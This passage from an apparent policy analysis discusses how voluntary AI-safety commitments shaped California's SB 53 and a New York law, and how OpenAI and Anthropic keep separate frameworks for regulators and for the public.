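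The voluntary promises seem to have shaped what the American laws contain more than whether they passed. They gave legislators a set of duties that large companies could hardly call impossible, since the companies already carried out many of them. That probably made SB 53 easier to pass than SB 1047, but it also limited what the law required. In New York, technology companies lobbied against the stricter bill, and the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the final law goes no further in substance than California's. Neither governor would accept much more than what companies were already doing.

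Companies' views can shift after an accident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. The Seoul commitments and three years of voluntary frameworks had not led the company to take that position.

The laws make voluntary follow-up less important for a company such as OpenAI, which now answers to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento. It still matters for companies the laws don't cover, and for the promise to stop. Penalties may also make companies more careful about what they write down. Downs and colleagues observed that governments seldom sign treaties they expect to break, and a company that chooses its own legal duties has the same reason to choose easy ones. OpenAI's two frameworks don't fit that prediction neatly,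 since the one it wrote for the law covers loss of control and the voluntary one does not. But both OpenAI and Anthropic now have one document for regulators and another that describes their wider approach, so anyone who grades their promises needs to check which a court could enforce.
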